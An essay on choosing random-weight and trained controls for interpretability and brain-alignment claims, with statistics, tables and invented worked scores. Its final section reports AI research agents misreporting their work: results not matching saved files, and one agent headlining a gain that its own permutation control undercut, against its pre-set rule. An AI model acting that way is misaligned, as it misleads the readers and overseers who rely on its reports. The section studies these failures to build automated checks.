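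If a finding must beat every control, the number of controls needs no correction, because each extra one only makes a false positive less likely. Testing many hypotheses does need a correction. If all 141 of Kendiukhov's hypotheses had been false, about 7 would still have passed a single test at the 0.05 level. Kendiukhov guarded against this by repeating tests across tissues and random seeds. The seeds changed only the sample of genes and the split into training and test data, so the repeated tests don't show whether another training run would give the same result. The study also compares scGPT with Geneformer, a separately trained model, and recommends such comparisons as a standard check.

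The rule applies only to controls that remove the claimed source of the result. For a claim about linear readability, for example, a random rotation of the trained activations doesn't belong on the list, because it leaves linear readability unchanged.

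## Choosing the control for a given claim

Researchers who support a claim with a random-weight control rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The trained network scores higher than the control.
2. The two networks differ only in the factor that the claim credits.
3. The score responds to that factor.

Researchers conclude that a factor explains the gap between two networks' scores. If the networks differed only in that factor, any real gap would prove that the score responds to it. In practice, some other differences remain, so researchers need separate evidence that the score responds to the credited factor and not to one of those.

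### Objections to the premises

The first premise can fail by chance, especially with few random networks. When Parra compared language models with brain recordings, all five models trained on stories beat all three random-weight models on two datasets. If training made no difference, the random models would take the bottom three places 1 time in 56, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.036. Parra's main test, which corrected for 12 comparisons, gave 0.145. Using more random networks reduces this risk and takes little compute, because they need no training. If the five trained models had beaten ten random ones, the p-value would have been 0.0007.

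The usual objection to the second premise is that no randomization removes exactly one thing. A fresh initialization changes both the size and the arrangement of the weights, while a shuffle keeps their size but changes the size of the activations. Strictly speaking, the premise is always false, but the argument still holds if the other differences are too small to produce the gap. Researchers can test that by standardizing the activations so that their scale can't affect the readout, or by measuring a side effect and estimating its influence, as Tuckute and colleagues did with dimensionality. They can also add a second control that removes the same factor but has different side effects.

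Sometimes the other differences between a network and its control explain most or all of an apparent advantage. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reexamined a network wired according to a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain, that had seemed to do better early in training than a randomly wired network. The advantage almost disappeared when both networks used the same random initialization and the random wiring preserved each unit's number of connections.

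Published controls often have this problem. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) audited 25 published comparisons that tested whether models of tabular data use the meaning of the text in the tables. For one type of claim, 1 control met all three of the audit's requirements, 11 failed at least one, and 6 had descriptions too incomplete to judge. The comparisons weren't a random sample of the literature, and a claim with a poor control may still be true.

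The gap between a trained network's score and a random network's score measures only what training added, not how much the trained network represents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the layers of BERT that did no better than random networks on parts of speech still contain the information, much of which was already in the token embeddings. It therefore makes sense to subtract the random network's score even though that network may compute something real, as an untrained recurrent network does when it combines neighboring words.

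The objection is harder to answer if training replaces the random network's features with different ones. Suppose a random network scores 70% because the probe memorizes combinations of words, and a trained network scores 76% because it represents grammar. The 6-point gap understates what the network learned, which can't be seen from the original sentences alone, but testing both networks on sentences with new words might give 52% and 74%, a gap of 22 points.

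The third premise fails when the score responds to something other than the credited factor, as Leutenegger's RSA scores responded to image contrast. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this mismatch from estimation error, explanations that fit poorly, and incompatible explanations that fit equally well. Its example is a researcher who finds that a concept is linearly decodable and reports that the network computes it. Researchers can check the third premise on cases with known answers. The score should rise when they add the factor to a network that lacks it, and stay the same when they change only a side effect, for example by doubling the activations.

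### When there is no gap

Some researchers conclude that a network learned nothing about a property from training because the trained network scores no higher than the untrained one. This inference assumes that the control contains nothing the network learned, and that the score would have risen if the network had learned the property.

A control with trained embeddings or learned covariances violates the first of these. Parra's results show how the second can fail. On recordings from electrodes in patients who read sentences word by word, models trained on stories scored 0.170 and random ones scored 0.175. Yet the story-trained models had learned a good deal of English. One picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. As a group, the story-trained models also did better than random networks on other brain data.

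The test may also be too weak to detect a realistic effect. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changes graphs built from a language model's SAE features. On ordinary text, fine-tuning changed the overlap between graphs by 0.025. On prompts about using software tools, the test could detect only changes of about 0.081 or more, so finding no effect there is very weak evidence that there was none.

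Redundancy can hide a component's role. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which units A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output because B still carries X. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, so the network does use A.

A component may also work only with the parts it trained alongside, so it can score poorly in another model even if it learned something useful. Parra copied all 12 layers of a story-trained model into four models trained on code, but kept the code models' embeddings. On one set of brain data, three of these hybrids scored about 0.07 and the fourth −0.01, compared with 0.114 for the story-trained model. When Parra copied the embeddings too, copying just the first four layers was enough to bring every hybrid up to about 0.114.

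Finding no gap can still support a limited claim, and a confidence interval shows how large an effect remains plausible. For the electrode recordings, the 95% interval for the effect of training on stories was −0.018 to 0.009, so a gain much above 0.01 is unlikely. On one set of sentence-reading scans, the interval for the effect of training on code was −0.032 to 0.040. Training on stories added 0.057 on the same data, and a gain of 0.040 would be most of that, so this is only weak evidence that code training doesn't help.

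### Matching controls to claims

This table gives a suitable control for eight common claims.

| Claim | Control | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A layer makes information easier to read than it is in the input | The same readout on the input, or on a random projection of equal width | Trained embeddings count as input only if the claim is about the layers above them |
| Training made a property easier to read | Several fresh initializations, drawn with the original scheme | Missing normalization statistics or a scale-sensitive readout can distort the gap |
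| Particular training data taught the network the property | The same architecture trained on other data or on scrambled labels | The amount of training or the tokenizer may also differ |
| The arrangement of the weights matters, beyond their size | Shuffled or moment-matched weights | Both also change the size of the activations |
| The network needs what one layer learned | That layer returned to its step-0 weights | Other layers may compensate for the change, or may no longer fit |
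| Single units have meanings | A random rotation of the layer's activations | Rotation after a ReLU creates negative activations |
| A weight spectrum shows learned structure | An entrywise shuffle of the matrix | A few very large weights can create outliers even after the shuffle |
| An analysis tool learned something about the network | The trained network, analyzed with a partly or fully random tool | The control is too tight if the important part of the tool can still learn |

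Many claims combine two of these. "This unit learned to detect faces" credits both training and the individual unit, so testing it requires both a fresh initialization and a rotation. "The network learned grammar from English text" credits both training and the data.

For the last row, *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* is a good example. It repeated its main analysis with random directions in place of the trained SAE's encoder, matching the number of features and how many were active at once. But it used only one random draw.

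A control's result applies only to the task tested. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, pretraining raised one model's AUC by about 10 points on one set of brain-wave recordings and by 19 on a dementia task. The paper concludes that the contribution of pretrained weights depends on the task.

### Claims about the training data

A claim about what a network learned from particular data needs a control network trained the same way on different data, not one with random weights. Millet and King's networks trained on everyday sounds are an example of such a control.

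Parra used both kinds of control to find out why language models trained on code can predict brain responses to English. Code might teach abstract structure that language also has. Models trained on high-level code such as Python should then do better than models trained on machine code. But if the models' success has little to do with code, training on English should give much better results.

Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, five each on children's stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code. All the models shared a tokenizer and a training procedure. A regression then predicted brain activity from their activations. The table gives the average correlation over all 12 layers.

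| Brain data | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, 243 sentences read | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Scans, 1,000 sentences read | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Scans, stories heard | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrodes, sentences read word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

In the first two rows, the story-trained models clearly beat the code-trained ones. A comparison with random models alone couldn't have shown that English was responsible, because training on any text might have raised the scores. The code models make that explanation unlikely, because they scored about the same as random networks, and no layer showed the predicted order from Python down to machine code on any dataset. In the last two rows, the difference between stories and code wasn't significant after correction.

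The comparison isn't perfectly matched. All the models had the same training budget, which covered the Python data 6.8 times but only about a third of the assembly data. Almost two thirds of the Python files were exact duplicates. The story-trained models had also seen many of the words in the test sentences, but so had the Python models. To test the effect of familiar words, Parra replaced every content word in the stories with an invented one and trained new models. The new models scored 0.115, compared with 0.107 for models trained on the original stories, so familiar word forms don't seem to explain the story-trained models' advantage.

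An earlier study, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025), used a less closely matched trained control. It compared text-trained models with three models trained on proteins, whose activations showed almost no relationship to the brain data. But a tokenizer designed for proteins probably preserves much less of an English sentence than one designed for text. The later study removes that difference by using a shared tokenizer.

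For classifiers, a network trained on scrambled labels is often the best control, because it sees the same inputs but can't learn how they relate to the real labels. Language models have no separate labels, so the nearest equivalent is to scramble the text. Parra trained models on stories with shuffled word order, with each content word replaced by a random one of the same part of speech, or with both changes. Neither change alone detectably lowered the score for how well the models matched the brain, but both together lowered it from 0.107 to 0.096. These results are evidence against a claim that the match depends on learning normal word order, though they come from three models per condition and one dataset.

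The same principle applies to further training. Parra updated only the embeddings of one model for each type of code. Training them on stories raised the average score by 0.028, while the same amount of training on the model's own code raised it by 0.002. Without the second condition, it would be unclear whether the improvement came from English or just from extra training.

### A worked example with five scores

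The following scores are invented and separate from the earlier example. A linear probe predicts a yes-or-no property of sentences, for which guessing scores 50%. The probe scores 61% on a random projection of the input, 68% on a fresh initialization, 74% with moment-matched weights, 75% with shuffled weights and 82% on the trained network. All five probes use the same number of features and the same fitting procedure.

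| Comparison | Difference in points | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Input projection and guessing | 11 | The probe can read some of the property from the input |
| Fresh initialization and input projection | 7 | The untrained architecture makes the property easier to read |
| Moment-matched and fresh initialization | 6 | The learned mean and spread of the weights help, even in a random arrangement |
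| Shuffled and moment-matched | 1 | Other features of the weight values may help slightly |
| Trained and shuffled | 7 | The learned arrangement makes the property easier to read |

Training added 14 points, the difference between 82% and 68%. A researcher who compared the trained network only with the input projection would attribute 21 points to training, including 7 that come from the architecture. A researcher who used only the shuffled control would attribute 7 points to training and miss the contribution of the weight values.

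The 1-point difference is probably too small to interpret. If the test has 1,000 sentences and exactly one of the two networks is right on 200 of them, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. The 6-point difference is clearer, but it could reflect a penalty in the probe that favors larger activations. Standardizing the activations and refitting the probe would test that.

The contributions also depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose the researcher gives the trained network's weight matrices the mean and spread they had before training, and the network still scores 81%. The learned mean and spread then add 6 points to a random arrangement of weights but only 1 point to the learned arrangement. The learned arrangement adds 13 points at the original mean and spread but only 8 over the moment-matched weights. The 14 points can therefore be divided into 6 and 8 or into 1 and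 13, and neither is the true division. It is better to say that the learned mean and spread add 6 points "in a random arrangement" than that they explain 6 of the 14.

None of the five scores shows which data mattered or whether the network uses the property. If a network trained on sentences with shuffled word order scored 80%, 12 of the 14 points wouldn't depend on normal word order in the training text. The researcher might then have to drop a claim about learned grammar but could keep the claim about training.

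### What an automated check could do

AI systems now write research papers, and some evidence suggests that they neglect controls. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gave four coding agents 40 scientific datasets and had a language model grade their claims. The agents earned 78% to 81% of the points for traceable evidence but only 11% to 16% of those for testing controls and competing explanations. All four agents used the same midrange model with its reasoning mode off, so stronger models may do better. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found almost no independent checks for confounding factors in experiments designed by agents.

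An agent can also run the right control and ignore the result. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes an AI-written study of whether features from satellite images help match similar wetlands. Randomly permuted features changed the results as much as the real ones did, but the agent still presented the improvement in the abstract, contrary to a rule it had written in advance. A second AI system reran the study and caught the problem, and the agent withdrew the claim.

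Software can carry out many of the checks on a random-weight control without interpreting the claim:

- compare the sorted values of the trained and control matrices, to confirm that a shuffle is really a shuffle
- check that the layers described as unchanged are identical, and that the control's outputs differ from the trained network's
- compare the initialization scheme and normalization statistics with the paper's description
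- confirm that both networks had the same readout, number of features and rule for choosing a layer
- count the random draws and training runs, then recalculate the gap and its interval
- run missing baselines, such as a random projection of the input.

These checks need the code and saved results as well as the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) recommends that journals and conferences require code and logs for AI-generated research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 agent-written papers with their files. The reported results didn't match the files in 5% of the papers by one agent, 31% by another and 77% by a third.

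*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated checker on 30 interpretability projects. The checker found 67 of the 87 problems human experts had found, and 51 more. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average without access to the code or the ability to run it. In one project, it noticed that removing a supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The human reviewer had said only that the justification was insufficient.

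Baselines are also becoming easier to build automatically. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) measures the share of a method's gain over a trivial predictor that a simple baseline can recover. In the worked example, the input projection recovers 11 of the 32 points gained over guessing, or 34%.

Matching each claim to its control is harder, though part of it is routine. For *The novelty exposed* (2026), two language models independently listed the claims and tests in 40 reports on open-weight models, and a script confirmed that the passages they quoted appeared in the reports. Only four of the reports mentioned more than one training run or gave the spread across runs. *AblationBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can suggest missing experiments by comparing their suggestions with reviewers' requests on 350 conference submissions. In 41 of 50 papers checked, the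 authors had accepted the reviewers' suggestions.

Other steps depend on what the claim means. The checker has to work out which factor is supposed to explain the result, whether the control keeps part of that factor, and whether the score measures it. Bai and colleagues report that the 20 problems only humans found involved interpretation and scope. In a similar example from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering for a study of personas in language models, but a human expert objected that the method had no advantage over alternatives of equal capacity. The agents' own final review made a different criticism.

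Fujimura's AI reviewer shows that language models can do some of this interpretation, but they need testing too. Kundu asked a language model to identify networks' tasks from their weights, included some untrained networks, and always allowed "untrained" as an answer. A model that confidently named a task for an untrained network would be relying on its expectations. A checker of controls could be tested similarly, by keeping the experiment the same and changing only the claim. If the control keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the layers above them, the checker should accept it for a claim about those layers and reject it for a claim about everything the network learned.
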